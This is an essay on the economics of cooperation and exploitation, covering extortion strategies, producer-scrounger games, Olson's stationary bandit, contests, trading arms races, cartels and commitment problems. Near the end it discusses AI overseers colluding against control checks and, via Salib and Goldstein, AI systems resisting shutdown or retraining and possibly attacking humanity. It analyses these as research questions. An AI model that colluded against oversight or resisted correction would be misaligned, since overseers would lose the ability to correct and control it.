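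Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had either resented an unfair human or had too little time to learn. They repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. Generosity again earned more when the students didn't know. Extortion earned more only when they both knew and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.94 points per round compared with 2.26 for generosity. In the last 60 of those rounds, the extortioners averaged 3.13, more than mutual cooperation would have earned.

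The victims in both experiments had no other partner, so their only defence was to withhold cooperation, and many stopped doing so once there was nobody to be angry with. Extortion can also pay between humans, but D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at it only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing theirs alone. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

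Being able to end a partnership can even help the exploiter, if the victim has more to lose from ending it. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game with unequal power and replaceable partners. The thirteen powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for the sixteen who did not. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents.

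### Producers and scroungers

Biologists who study animals feeding in groups often find exploitation that persists. In their producer-scrounger game, producers search for food while scroungers watch for other animals' finds and join in. Suppose a share p of a group of G animals are producers, and each producer finds one patch of F food items per hour. The finder eats a items before anyone else arrives, and then it and all the scroungers divide the rest equally. If each of these portions is m, the hourly incomes are:

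- producer: a + m
- scrounger: pGm

Since (1 − p)G scroungers share with one finder, m is (F − a) / (1 + (1 − p)G). Setting the two incomes equal and solving for p gives

p = a/F + 1/G.

With ten animals, ten items per patch and four items for the finder, p is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The incomes for different numbers of scroungers show why the group moves towards that value.

| Scroungers among ten animals | Each producer gets | Each scrounger gets |
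|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 4.75 | 2.25 |

A single scrounger among nine producers does extremely well. As others copy it, there are fewer finds and more animals at each, so the returns from scrounging fall much faster than the returns from producing. When there are too many scroungers, producers get more food, so some scroungers switch back to producing. Victims therefore cannot run out in this model. A resistant type cannot replace the scroungers, the way TIT FOR TAT replaced Harrington's rule, unless finders can eat almost all of each patch before the others arrive, which means more than nine tenths of it in a group of ten.

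*An asymmetric producer-scrounger game*, on the feeding of young coho salmon, finds the same pattern when it puts roughly realistic values into a similar model. Both tactics yield less as scroungers increase, and the return from scrounging falls more steeply. In *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017) taught a new feeding task to great tits in five areas. Within four weeks, the birds in every area had divided into producers and scroungers, and individuals kept to their roles over three years. Larger local populations had proportionally more scroungers. The formula also gives a higher proportion of scroungers in larger groups, since 1/G shrinks, although a local population is not quite the same as a feeding group.

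In the mixture of five producers and five scroungers, both earn the same, so the limit on exploitation doesn't make producing the better occupation. Everyone earns 5, half of what they would get if everyone produced. Scrounging can also absorb most of the benefit of a new skill. Suppose producers learn to find patches twice as rich, with 20 items, but still eat only four before the others arrive. The share of producers then falls to 0.3, and everyone's income rises only to 6. If they could secure eight items instead of four, half the group would go on producing and incomes would double to 10.

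### Exploiters who keep cooperators going

Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, found a mixture in which the exploiters make cooperation more common. They studied public goods games, where group members decide how much to contribute to a project that benefits them all. In experiments, about one participant in ten follows a pattern they call hump-shaped. These participants match others' contributions up to about half of the maximum, then give less as others give more, so they free-ride only on groups that already contribute a lot.

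The three researchers simulated this strategy alongside unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators who match the others throughout, and pure defectors. Each population began with only defectors. In groups of twelve, with a project that yields little until contributions approach half of the maximum, partial exploiters eventually made up about 56 per cent of the population and unconditional cooperators about 23 per cent. Without partial exploiters, defectors took over in groups of nine or more and contributions almost ceased.

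The reason is easiest to see if the project yields nothing below the threshold. A group made up only of partial exploiters never gets past it. Adding one unconditional cooperator always gets the group past the threshold, and she can gain more from the project than she contributes. In a group of defectors, she would contribute and get nothing back. Among partial exploiters, then, unconditional cooperators benefit more from cooperating as they become rarer, so their numbers can recover.

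In groups of four, conditional cooperators made up about 96 per cent of the population, and partial exploiters were rare. In groups of sixteen, defectors were the most common type and the cooperation rate fell to about 5 per cent. In groups of intermediate size, partial exploiters persist because they take only part of what they could, and in a stable mixture they earn the same as the cooperators they exploit.

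### Roving and stationary bandits

Unlike animals in the producer-scrounger game, people often can't change roles. *An evolutionary perspective on social inequality and health disparities* applies the game to human societies and argues that ideology, along with force and threats, helps keep exploitative hierarchies in place. An exploiter who can hold on to his victims has a reason to look after them. The economist Mancur Olson based a theory of government on this in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he finds, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit controls a territory and keeps rivals out, so he does better by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to produce. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects but also fought the roving bandits. Most of his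 subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits.

A simple calculation, which is not Olson's, shows how much restraint to expect. Suppose a village would harvest 100 units if it could keep everything, and harvests one unit less for each percentage point it expects to lose. If the bandit regularly takes 40 per cent, the harvest is 60 and he gets 24. He also gets 24 if he takes 60 per cent, because the harvest falls to 40. He gets the most, 25, by taking half of a harvest of 50. If he seized all 50 one year, the villagers would plant nothing the next.

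Whether he holds back depends on his discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much he values next year's income relative to this year's. Taking 25 every year is worth 25/(1 − δ) to him, which is more than 50 only if δ is above one half. A bandit who expects to lose his territory soon has a low δ and behaves like a roving one. Olson similarly concluded that an autocrat who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in that time.

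A patient bandit will even invest in his victims. If a canal would increase every harvest by half, his yearly take would rise from 25 to 37.5, and the villagers would gain another 12.5 between them. He would pay up to 12.5 a year for the canal but refuse to pay 20, although it would be worth 25 a year to him and the villagers together. Coram's pirate, who farmed his one producer, showed restraint for similar reasons.

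A stationary bandit doesn't run out of victims, because he makes sure that they recover. They are better off than victims of roving bandits, but the claim that cooperative skill benefits cooperators more than exploiters is weaker here than in any of the other cases. Suppose 25 villagers learn to work together so well that the harvest rises by half without a canal. Each villager gains 0.5 a year, while the bandit gains 12.5. Being able to leave would protect the villagers better than the bandit's patience does. If they could move to a territory where the ruler takes only 30 per cent, he would have to lower his own rate or lose the harvest. Serfdom prevented this by forbidding peasants to leave the land.

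## What does skill do when one side's gain is mostly another's loss?

Olson's bandit took half of what the villagers gained by working together, but the harvest still grew. When two heirs sue each other over a house, the total they can share hardly changes whatever they do, and the more skilful one gains mainly at the other's expense. Most dealings lie between these two cases, and whether cooperative skill benefits cooperators more than exploiters depends a great deal on which case a dealing is closer to.

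### Splitting a game in two

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give an exact way to separate common interest from conflict. Any two-player game with payoffs in money splits, in only one way, into a game where both players always get the same and a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. If A gets a and B gets b, then

- a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2
- b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2

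The first term is the shared part, the average of the two payoffs. The second is the rivalrous part, half of their difference. The Prisoner's Dilemma splits like this:

| | Payoffs (A, B) | Shared part, for each | Rivalrous part (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only A defects | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Only B defects | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

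Defecting always raises the rivalrous part of a player's payoff by 2.5. It lowers the shared part by 0.5 if the partner cooperates and by 1.5 if the partner defects, so the defector's net gain is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

We can roughly measure how zero-sum a setting is by comparing how much the rivalrous part and the shared part vary across outcomes. In a pure conflict, the shared part never changes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shared part varies by 2, from 1 to 3, while the rivalrous part varies by 5, so the standard model of cooperation is mostly a conflict by this measure. The measure is rough because it counts outcomes that nobody would choose. It also needs payoffs in a common unit, since doubling one player's numbers changes the split.

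Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two players should agree on if they can make binding deals and pay each other. Their example has two hot-dog vendors in a beach town, with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1. If both go to the same place, they share the customers equally. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn 300 and 100 dollars. If the second vendor went to the airport, they would earn 680 in total, but he would get only 80.

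The proposed settlement gives each vendor 340, the highest possible shared part, then adds 100 for the first vendor and subtracts 100 for the second, because she can guarantee herself 100 in the rivalrous part. She gets 440 and he gets 240. To reach these amounts, she works at the beach, he works at the airport, and she pays him 160. Each is 140 better off than if they had both gone to the beach.

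Under this rule, if the vendors use skill at cooperating to raise their best total by 20, each gets 10 more. If the first vendor uses skill at conflict to raise what she can guarantee herself in the rivalrous part by 10, she also gets 10 more, but the second vendor gets 10 less.

A player can gain at the other's expense with a threat that she never carries out. Suppose player A in the Prisoner's Dilemma acquires a weapon. If she uses it, she gets 0 and B loses 4, whatever B does. Her guaranteed rivalrous part is now 2, so the settlement moves from 3 each to 5 for her and 1 for him. They still cooperate, but B transfers 2 to her and ends up with no more than he would get from mutual defection. If B acquires the same weapon, the settlement returns to 3 each. The cancelling claim, that adversaries' gains in coercive skill offset each other, holds exactly here because neither player gives up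 any payoff to acquire a weapon and neither uses it.

Each player still has a reason to acquire such a weapon. Kalai and Kalai derive their solution from axioms, one of which is that an additional option never lowers the value of the game to the player who has it. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013), they show that the major theories of bargaining in which players first choose their threats all lead to the same settlement, as long as the players can pay each other. If A cannot bind herself to a threat, her position is weaker, because using this weapon would leave her with less than mutual defection would.

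### A pie that hardly grows

Suppose two heirs have an estate worth 10, which they would split equally by default. Working together well, perhaps by waiting for the right moment to sell the house, can raise the total to 10.5 at most, an extra 0.25 each. Skilful bargaining can move 2 from one heir's share to the other's. An heir with time to learn only one of these skills therefore gains eight times as much from bargaining. Teamwork would have to add 4 to the estate, or 40 per cent, to benefit that heir as much.

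In the random-meeting model, cooperators gain more only if d < pg. Here the extra amount taken (d) is 2 and the extra amount each partner earns (g) is 0.25, so the condition fails even if everyone else is a cooperator (p = 1).

If both heirs become better bargainers, the effects cancel and each gets 5.25. But suppose the skill comes from a lawyer who costs 1. If only one heir hires a lawyer, that heir gets 6.25 and the other gets 3.25. If both do, each gets 4.25, and neither has a reason to dismiss their lawyer, since that would save 1 and lose 2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the fees are twice what the heirs could have gained by working together in two such estates.

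### When both sides fight better

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the standard model for fights that use up resources, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys. Two sides compete for a prize of 100. If A spends x and B spends y, A wins with probability x/(x + y), and both lose what they spent. A's expected net gain is

100x/(x + y) − x.

One more unit of spending raises A's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so A should keep spending until 100y/(x + y)² falls to 1. When the sides are equal, the expression becomes 25/x, so each side spends 25, wins half the time and nets 25 on average. They could have divided the prize peacefully and had 50 each.

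Better fighters can differ from worse ones in two ways. They may get more from each unit of effort. If both sides become three times as effective, A's chance of winning is 3x/(3x + 3y), which is the same as before because the threes cancel. Alternatively, effort may become more decisive. The model represents this with an exponent r, so that A's chance is xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). A side that spends twice as much as its opponent wins two times out of three when r is 1 and four times out of five when r is 2. Equal sides each spend 25r, so when r is 2 they spend 50 each and together waste the whole prize.

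| Contest for a prize of 100 | Each side spends | Chances of winning | Net gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | 25 | 50%, 50% | 25, 25 |
| Both sides three times as effective | 25 | 50%, 50% | 25, 25 |
| Effort more decisive (exponent 2) | 50 | 50%, 50% | 0, 0 |
| One side three times as effective | 18.75 | 75%, 25% | 56.25, 6.25 |

The claim that improvements cancel out holds for the chances of winning in the first three rows, but in the third row the improvement also makes both sides lose everything they would have gained. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, note that theorists usually keep the exponent at or below 2, because with a higher exponent the formula has the parties spending more than the prize is worth.

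Unequal gains in skill do not cancel out. When one side becomes three times as effective, it nets 31.25 more than before and the other nets 18.75 less. Both spend the same amount, and less than in an equal contest, because spending is less worthwhile in a lopsided one. Total waste falls from 50 to 37.5, so their combined income rises even though the weaker side loses three quarters of its own. Experimenters have also found gaps in bargaining results between stronger and weaker AI negotiators.

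If the unequal sides settled, they could share the 37.5 they would otherwise spend on fighting. Splitting that saving equally would leave the stronger side with 75 and the weaker with 25, so learning to settle is worth 18.75 to each. But the terms still depend on relative strength. Two equal sides who had learned to settle would get 50 each. If one then became three times as effective as the other, it would gain 25 at the other's expense without a fight. A side more than about 2.4 times as effective as its opponent nets more from fighting than the 50 it would get from an equal split, so it has no reason to accept equal terms even though fighting is wasteful.

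Being able to trade after the fight doesn't always help. If the loser values the prize more than the winner does, the winner can sell it to the loser, and both gain from the sale. But the prospect of a sale can make the prize more worth fighting for. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues describe earlier work in which the extra spending on the fight sometimes outweighed the benefit of the sale. In their own model, the highest possible total loss is generally smaller when the two sides can trade.

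Adding contenders increases the waste. With an exponent of 1 and ten equal contenders, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance of the prize, so they waste 90 altogether. Corchón also considers people who can either join a contest or do productive work. If production would bring each of them 4, they keep joining until there are five contenders, who each spend 16 and net 4 on average. That is what they would have earned by working, so the prize of 100 has made none of them better off.

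Some contests produce something useful. Corchón distinguishes fights over a monopoly, which a planner concerned with welfare would stop, from research competitions, which the same planner might subsidise. Effort is wasted when it produces nothing except a better chance of winning.

### Can deterrence keep the peace?

Dafoe and his co-authors argued that two sides with the most destructive skills will hold back, because each can do terrible harm. Tullock's model doesn't allow for this restraint, because both sides lose what they spend whether or not they use it. Nor could both sides keep spending nothing, since, as Corchón points out, the smallest effort by either one would then win the whole prize.

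A different calculation shows how deterrence could work. Suppose an attack would bring the attacker 20, and retaliation would cost it 50. The attacker holds back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 40 per cent. If both sides become twice as destructive, retaliation costs 100 and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Greater destructive power thus makes attacks less attractive even when the attacker doubts that the victim will respond.

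Skill also makes each failure worse. If every failure now does twice the damage, the two sides are better off only if failures become less than half as frequent. We can't tell from the nuclear record whether that has happened. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. But even if the risk had been 1 per cent every year, there would have been about a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for 77 years.

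Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked and to be able to hit back. A state can usually tell where a missile came from, but a pensioner whose account has been emptied seldom knows who did it. And when only one side has a weapon, that side can profit from threatening to use it, as player A did by collecting 2 from B without attacking. Deterrence therefore supports the cancelling claim best between a few well-armed parties who can identify each other, and it gives little protection to anyone who can't retaliate on a similar scale.

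### A race measured in millionths of a second

Financial markets contain one of the few arms races that researchers have measured directly. When the price of a share index changes in Chicago, offers to buy and sell related securities elsewhere become out of date. The fastest trading firm can buy at the old price before the firm that posted it cancels the offer. Economists call this latency arbitrage. All the firms saw the same public news, so the winner adds no information, and its profit is the other firm's loss.

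Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of the exchanges, which process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, describes their study of two securities that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity to profit from a gap between the two prices shrank from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but it remained just as profitable. In 2010, one company opened a 300-million-dollar cable that cut the journey time between Chicago and New York from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Within a few years, firms were switching to microwave towers and lasers, which were faster still.

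Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races directly. Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeeded, so they obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, which also showed the failed attempts and who had made them. There were on average 537 races a day for the shares of each of the hundred largest companies, and the winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about 2 pounds, but races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume. The economists estimate that about 5 billion dollars a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, which is separate from the amount firms spend trying to win it.

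One of six firms won in 82 per cent of the races, and one of the same six lost in 87 per cent, so they were mostly racing each other, and much of their speed cancelled out. But some of the gains came from slower participants. In races, the six firms did about 80 per cent of the buying and selling at posted prices, but had posted only about 42 per cent of those prices. Investors also pay, because firms that expect to lose races widen the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without such races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent.

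Faster trading once created value. Aquilina and colleagues credit the change from human to electronic trading with clear reductions in trading costs, most of which seem to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a similar history, in which early trading algorithms narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, but later competition over speed became a Prisoner's Dilemma whose cost falls on investors. The same skill can thus be mostly cooperative at first and mostly rivalrous once it has produced most of the surplus it can.

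Budish and colleagues propose processing orders in batches, perhaps every tenth of a second, so that being a millionth of a second faster would hardly matter. Exchanges have little incentive to do this. According to *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, competition keeps their trading fees low, but they earn profits by selling fast connections to the firms in the race.

### Surplus that comes from outsiders

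Both sides of a trading race take part in it, but in many arrangements the people who lose have no part in the agreement. Suppose several firms can make a product for 20 per unit, and buyers will purchase 100 − P units when the price is P. If the firms compete, the price falls to 20 and buyers purchase 80 units, which are worth 3,200 more to them than they pay. If the firms form a cartel and raise the price to 60, they sell 40 units and earn 1,600 together, while the buyers' gain falls from 3,200 to 800.

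The cartel is positive-sum for the firms, whose total profit rises from zero to 1,600. But buyers lose 2,400, so firms and buyers together are 800 worse off. Of the 2,400 that buyers lose, 1,600 is a transfer to the firms and 800 is deadweight loss from the units that buyers no longer purchase.

The firms in a cartel need the skills that the positive-sum argument is about, since each could earn more by secretly undercutting the others. Because they cooperate with each other to exploit their customers, their gain from cooperating is the same money as their gain from exploiting, and it makes little sense to ask whether cooperators or exploiters gain more from the skill. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin gave the example of the Mafia, which sustains intense cooperation without courts, through social codes and careful screening of members. Dafoe added that exams, sports and markets all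 have rules against certain kinds of cooperation.

Groups that lobby for subsidies or favourable laws work in a similar way. Olson argued in 1965 that small groups often beat large ones because members of a large group leave the effort to each other. Corchón finds that this depends on the prize. If the prize is a law that benefits each member just as much however large the group is, the larger group makes more effort in total. If the prize is money the members must divide, each member of a large group has less to gain, and the smaller group can make more effort.

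In a calculation based on the model that Corchón describes, eight firms and 1,000 customers compete for a sum of money that the winning group will share equally. Extra effort becomes increasingly costly for each person, so doubling one's effort costs about 2.8 times as much. Before a group learns to organise, its members consider only their own share of the prize. Once organised, the group chooses the effort that is best for its members as a whole.

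| Who is organised | Firms' total effort, compared with the customers' | Firms' chance of winning | Cost to both groups, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 times | 83% | 1% |
| Only the firms | 20 times | 95% | 3% |
| Both groups | One fifth | 17% | 19% |

If only the firms learn to organise, the customers do even worse than before. If both groups learn, the customers usually win, but the struggle uses up almost a fifth of the prize, many times as much as when nobody was organised.

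Customers can't protect themselves by staying out of such a struggle. Bullock and Rutström built this feature into an experiment on groups competing for government favours. Players who stay out are exploited by those who take part, because they pay for the winner's subsidy, whereas in an ordinary Tullock contest they would simply get nothing.

### When wider skill protects outsiders

Dafoe's hypothesis was about skill that spreads widely, so its defenders can reply that outsiders will learn to cooperate too. The third row of the table supports this reply, though with a drawback. Outsiders who can bargain can break up even a coalition that has already formed. For example, three people divide 90 by majority vote, and two of them agree to take 45 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can offer one of them 50 and keep 40, which leaves both better off. The person now left out can then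 make a new offer, so nobody who is able to bargain has to stay excluded permanently.

Bargaining skill recovers less for the cartel's buyers. Returning to the competitive price would raise the total by 800, so both sides could gain if the buyers paid the firms to end the cartel. If they divide that 800 equally, the firms have 2,000 and the buyers 1,200. This removes the deadweight loss, but the buyers still have much less than the 3,200 they had under competition. Another supplier would protect them better. If an outside firm can make the product for 30, the cartel has to lower its price to just under 30. It then earns about 700, and the buyers' gain rises to about 2,450.

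Wider skill therefore helps outsiders most when they have something to offer, find organising worth the effort and can turn to someone else. Often they don't meet these conditions. For example, a cartel that takes 2,400 from 100,000 buyers costs each of them about two cents, which is too little for any buyer to spend an afternoon at a meeting.

Farm animals are the extreme case. Wiblin quoted the joke that democracy is "two wolves and a sheep deciding who to eat for lunch", and said it is almost literally true for pigs and cows. Unlike the third person in the example, they cannot offer anyone 50. Better cooperation among farmers, feed suppliers and supermarkets can make meat cheaper and so increase the number of animals kept. Some people argue, Wiblin said, that factory farming has caused enough suffering to outweigh everything humans have gained in the industrial era. Whether they are right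 depends on how much animal suffering counts, which cannot be worked out from a payoff table. If they are, the history used to argue for cooperation is one of net loss, and teaching more humans to cooperate would not reverse it; how the animals are treated depends on laws and on what humans care about.

Spreading cooperative skill more widely can itself cause harm. Dafoe explained that many methods for controlling AI systems have several systems check each other. A system with harmful aims finds it hard to cheat because it can't coordinate with overseers that developers trained differently. If more of the overseers become better at cooperating, they may also become better at colluding against these checks, leaving the people who rely on them outside the agreement. Dafoe thought this was probably one of the biggest safety downsides of cooperative AI research, but he still favoured the research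 because he expects so much to depend on global coordination.

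## When is one large betrayal worth more than continued cooperation?

Even after years of mutual gain, one partner may be able to get more from a single betrayal than from all future cooperation. For example, a bookkeeper who has never stolen may gain access to the firm's entire savings. The positive-sum argument relies on the gains from cooperation adding up over time, so its strength depends on how large a prize those gains can outweigh.

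### How much temptation cooperation can withstand

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, and each responds to a single defection by defecting forever. They have no harsher punishment, so if this one doesn't keep a player honest, a milder one won't either. Let R be what each gets when both cooperate, P what each gets when both defect, and T the temptation, which is the payoff from defecting once against a partner who cooperates. With a discount factor of δ, a player's two options are worth:

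- cooperating forever: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- defecting now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the threshold rises quickly with the temptation.

| Temptation | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | Average number of rounds this implies |
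|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 21 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 201 | 0.99 | 100 |

In the last column, δ is the chance of another round, which affects the calculation in the same way as impatience. The games in Axelrod's second tournament were so likely to continue after each move that cooperation could in theory have survived a temptation payoff of about 579, far above the actual 5.

A new skill can move the threshold either way. If it raises R from 3 to 5 and leaves a temptation of 21 unchanged, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If it also raises the temptation to 61, the threshold rises to 0.93. The threshold depends on how far each payoff exceeds the 1 that players get from mutual defection, so skill makes cooperation easier to sustain only if it raises that excess by a larger percentage for cooperating than for betraying.

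Meeting the threshold makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. A player who expects the other to defect forever still does best by defecting, however patient both are.

### Why cartels struggle in good years

The temptation to betray often changes from year to year. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, studied firms that keep prices high without a contract, relying only on the threat of future competition. Each firm learns the year's demand before it sets its price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market that year, but afterwards everyone sells at cost. The gain from cheating rises in a boom because it depends on that year's demand, while the punishment stays the same because it depends on average future demand.

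Suppose the cartel from the previous section, which charged 60 for a product that cost 20 to make, has four firms. Each earns 400 in an ordinary year and has a discount factor of 0.8. Half of all years are booms, when customers want about 46 more units at any price. In a boom, the most profitable price would be about 83, and each firm would earn about 1,000. But a firm that undercut the others would gain another 3,000, and the punishment would cost it only 2,800, which is four times its average yearly profit of 700.

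To prevent cheating, the firms have to lower the price in booms until each earns only 800. Average profit is then 600, so the punishment would cost a cheating firm 2,400, exactly what it would gain by cheating. That price is about 55, lower than in an ordinary year even though demand is higher.

Rotemberg and Saloner found some support for their theory in the railway cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the largest rail shipments. Low prices might have attracted the extra grain, so they also looked at causes of demand that the railways did not control. Ice closed the competing Great Lakes route for longest in 1881 and 1885. It closed the route for 58 days in both 1883 and 1884, but the national grain harvest was 12 per cent smaller in 1883, and only 1884 had a price war. The American car industry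 showed a similar pattern. Competitive pricing best fits the data for 1955, when production rose by 45 per cent, and collusive pricing fits the weaker years on either side.

This evidence covers a few years in two industries. A later study of American manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. That isn't strong evidence against the theory, because a cartel that lowers its price in time avoids a price war. The same study found that prices in industries with high profit margins tended to move more strongly against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted.

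### Steady growth and sudden prizes

Rotemberg and Saloner assumed that a good year doesn't help predict the next one. Steady growth has the opposite effect from a boom, because it makes the future worth more. If every payoff grows by 3 per cent a year, players act as if their discount factor were 1.03 times as large. Two players with a discount factor of 0.88 can't sustain cooperation against a temptation of 21, which requires at least 0.9. With 3 per cent growth, their effective discount factor is 0.906 and they can, even though the temptation grows too.

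A single unusually large prize makes defecting more tempting but doesn't make future cooperation more valuable. Players with a discount factor of 0.95 can resist defecting when its payoff is 41 or less. If defecting would bring 60 in one year, they can't rely on each other that year, however well they have cooperated before.

Cooperation can break down before the large payoff from betrayal is available. If both players know that cooperation will end in year ten, neither has anything to lose by defecting in year nine, so neither has a reason to cooperate in year eight either, and so on back to the present. Rotemberg and Saloner suspect that something similar happened on the railways. In midwinter, companies could judge from the thickness of the ice whether a price war was likely, and those that expected one had reason to cut prices at once.

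If the players don't know when a prize will appear, the prospect of it has the same effect as impatience. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that an irresistible prize will appear, that both players will try to take it and neither will gain, and that cooperation will then end for good. A discount factor of 0.95 then has the effect of 0.855. Players who could previously resist a temptation of 41 can no longer resist even 21.

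### Trade or seizure

In the game, a betrayed player loses only a payoff, but outside it a stronger party may be able to take what the weaker one owns. Suppose the stronger party earns 5 a year from trade and could instead seize goods worth 80 at a cost of 10. Trade is worth 5/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the stronger party's discount factor. That is 100 if δ is 0.95 and 50 if it is 0.9. Seizure yields 70, so the stronger party gains more from trade at 0.95, when it is more patient, and more from seizure at 0.9. The two options are equal at about 0.93.

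The weaker party can protect itself by making seizure more expensive. If seizing the goods costs 35 instead of 10, it yields only 45, and both parties prefer to trade. Growth can also make trade the better choice. If the trade grows by 4 per cent a year, it is worth about 78 at a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 70 from seizure.

Under the positive-sum argument, exploiters can take no more than their victims have, but that limit may be very high. Whoever takes a farm, a company or a country also takes everything it will produce in the future. If the weaker party's land yields 10 a year, and the stronger party could seize it for 10 and work it just as well, the stronger party would recover the 10 in the first year and keep the yield of every later year.

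| Option | Worth at a discount factor of 0.9 | Worth at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade that brings 5 a year | 50 | 100 |
| Seizing goods worth 80, at a cost of 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Seizing land that yields 10 a year, at a cost of 10 | 90 | 190 |

Seizing the land is the best option in both columns, and its advantage over trade is larger for the more patient party. An exploiter's patience protects the victim only if the exploiter takes something it can use only once. If it seizes a source of future income, such as land, a patient exploiter gives that income the same weight as future income from trade.

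Trade is again worth more than seizure if the land yields much less after the exploiter takes it. If it then yields only 4 a year, taking it is worth 30 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 70 at 0.95, less than trade in both cases. The yield may fall because the owners know the land better, or because people work harder for themselves, which is also why Olson's stationary bandit left his villagers part of the harvest. The weaker party is therefore safest when others cannot get the same value without its willing cooperation.

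### Promises that a stronger partner won't keep

Two sides may fight even when both would prefer a peaceful deal, because one of them will later be strong enough to break the deal. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell made this commitment problem central to the study of war.

Suppose two countries, A and B, share an income of 10 a year, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income and give the rest to the winner. This year they are equally strong, so each can expect 4 a year from a war, worth 40 after discounting. If they kept the peace and split the income equally forever, each would get 5 a year, worth 50.

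But from next year, B will be strong enough to win nine wars out of ten. It could then expect 7.2 a year from fighting, so it won't accept less, and A can get at most 2.8 a year. Even if B gives A the whole 10 this year, peace is worth only 35.2 to A. A does better by attacking now, which has an expected value of 40. B would promise A half of the income forever to prevent the attack, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

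Neither country is impatient or misinformed here, and both know that war is wasteful. They would need some way to stop B from using its future strength. Communicating better would not help, since A already understands B's intentions.

### Would advanced AI trade with people or dispossess them?

The same questions arise in a dispute about advanced AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AI systems that have their own goals, plan strategically and are powerful enough to have some chance of defeating humanity. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. An owner who finds that its goals are wrong has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, so the system has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If one side attacks a peaceful opponent, it gets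 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

A promise not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. With their numbers, humans could use AIs for human purposes, keep 3,500 of the 5,000 and leave the AIs 1,500. Both sides would be better off, since the AIs would get only 1,000 by fighting and humans only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. But if the prize were 3,999, no division would work, because the AIs need at least 1,000 and humans at least 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since every improvement for the AIs comes at humans' expense.

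They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then, for example, trade a vaccine design for computing time to use as it likes. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce. In the model, each side gains 3 from a deal, so after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

That figure leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only increase the number of deals required. This is true only if the parties are very patient. If each deal is worth 99 per cent as much as the one before, even an endless series of them is worth just 300. For the series to be worth 5,000, the discount factor must be at least 0.9994 per deal. If the parties make a deal every day, that corresponds to about 0.8 per year, which is not hard to meet, but if they make one deal a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough.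 The case for these rights therefore depends on the volume of trade being large compared with the gain from an attack, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements.

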